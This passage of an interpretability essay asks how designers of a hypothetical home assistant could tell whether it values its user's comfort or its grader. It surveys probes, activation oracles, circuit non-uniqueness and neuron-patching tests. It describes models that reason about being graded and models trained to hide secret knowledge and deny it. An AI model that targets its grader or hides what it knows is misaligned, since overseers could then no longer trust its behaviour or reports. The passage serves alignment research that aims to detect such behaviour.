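More recent work looks for representations of the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of it not put into words. Anthropic found that this awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment. According to Højmark and colleagues, suppressing the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows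 that the representation affects behaviour. However, an assistant that valued P would also have reason to think about the log, which is its main evidence about Maya, so an effect on behaviour does not by itself show that the grader is the goal.

### Asking about activations in plain language

A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage.

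They tested these oracles on models trained to hide what they knew, taken from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One kind replied in ways that fitted the user's gender but denied knowing it. Another gave hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. A much simpler approach, in which the tester writes the start of a confession and the model finishes it, was also very effective. The oracles matched or beat such methods on two of the three tasks.

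Maya's designers could therefore give an oracle the assistant's activations and ask what the assistant is trying to achieve. They would need to check the answer carefully, because Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence. The models in their tests also had only one or a few planted behaviours, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many ways.

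A more basic problem is that the answer may come from the input text or from what the reading model has itself learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier methods of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama, a model that saw only the original text scored 0.64 on average, the same as the better of two methods that read activations. With Ministral it scored 0.68, against 0.61. Li and colleagues could also reconstruct much of the input text from the activations and answer many of the questions from that. When the reading model had learned something that the model it was reading had not, it tended to answer from what it had learned.

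Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts by finetuning models on facts about fictional people and then giving them only a person's name. The oracles for open-weight models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. Some of the information must therefore have come from the models' weights. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

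If an oracle answered that the assistant wants Maya to be comfortable, it might be describing the assistant's goal, repeating the instructions in the prompt, or making a reasonable guess about home assistants. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the oracle learned to answer questions about a model's aims partly from cases where someone had written those aims into the instructions. Its own concept of a goal may therefore refer to the stated goal.

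### Several explanations of one network

Even a careful study of a network's internal workings may not produce a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In a network that computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on, they found 85 parts that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent logical interpretations. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

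Fewer explanations fit networks that had to learn several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. This resembles the theorems about interventions, where fewer models fit when conditions are more varied. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations need not be unique if they help people predict and control a network. That is reasonable when the explanations make the same predictions wherever it matters. But in Maya's case, two explanations could make the same predictions for every tested evening and different predictions about what the assistant will do when the log is open. The designers couldn't then treat them as interchangeable.

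Those networks were tiny, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a similar problem in small pretrained language models. Yavuz asked the models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose first step leads to Simba and whose final answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first-step question into the full question made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect. In 17 of the 28 cases, the 12 neurons included two non-overlapping groups that could each change the answer alone. Showing that one group matters therefore doesn't show that the mechanism is confined to it.

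Yavuz also found neurons that seemed important but carried no detectable information about the question. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, and the effect held on new questions. But replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. Setting the neurons to zero had disrupted something the model depended on, but there was no sign that they stored the answer.

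Maya's designers could make the same mistake if they switched off some neurons, saw the assistant stop heating the room, and concluded that they had found its concept of her preference. A better test would be to copy the activations of the neurons that seem to represent P from an evening when the room is right into an evening when it is cold, leaving the representations of the report and the log unchanged. If the assistant then acted as though its work were done, its behaviour would depend on what those neurons represent.

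To interpret that result, the designers must already know that the neurons represent P and not her report, and they cannot learn this from clean evenings. They would need to check the neurons on an evening when Maya praises a cold room. To separate P from her opinion, they would also need to check them on an evening when she sincerely approves of a room that is filling with gas.
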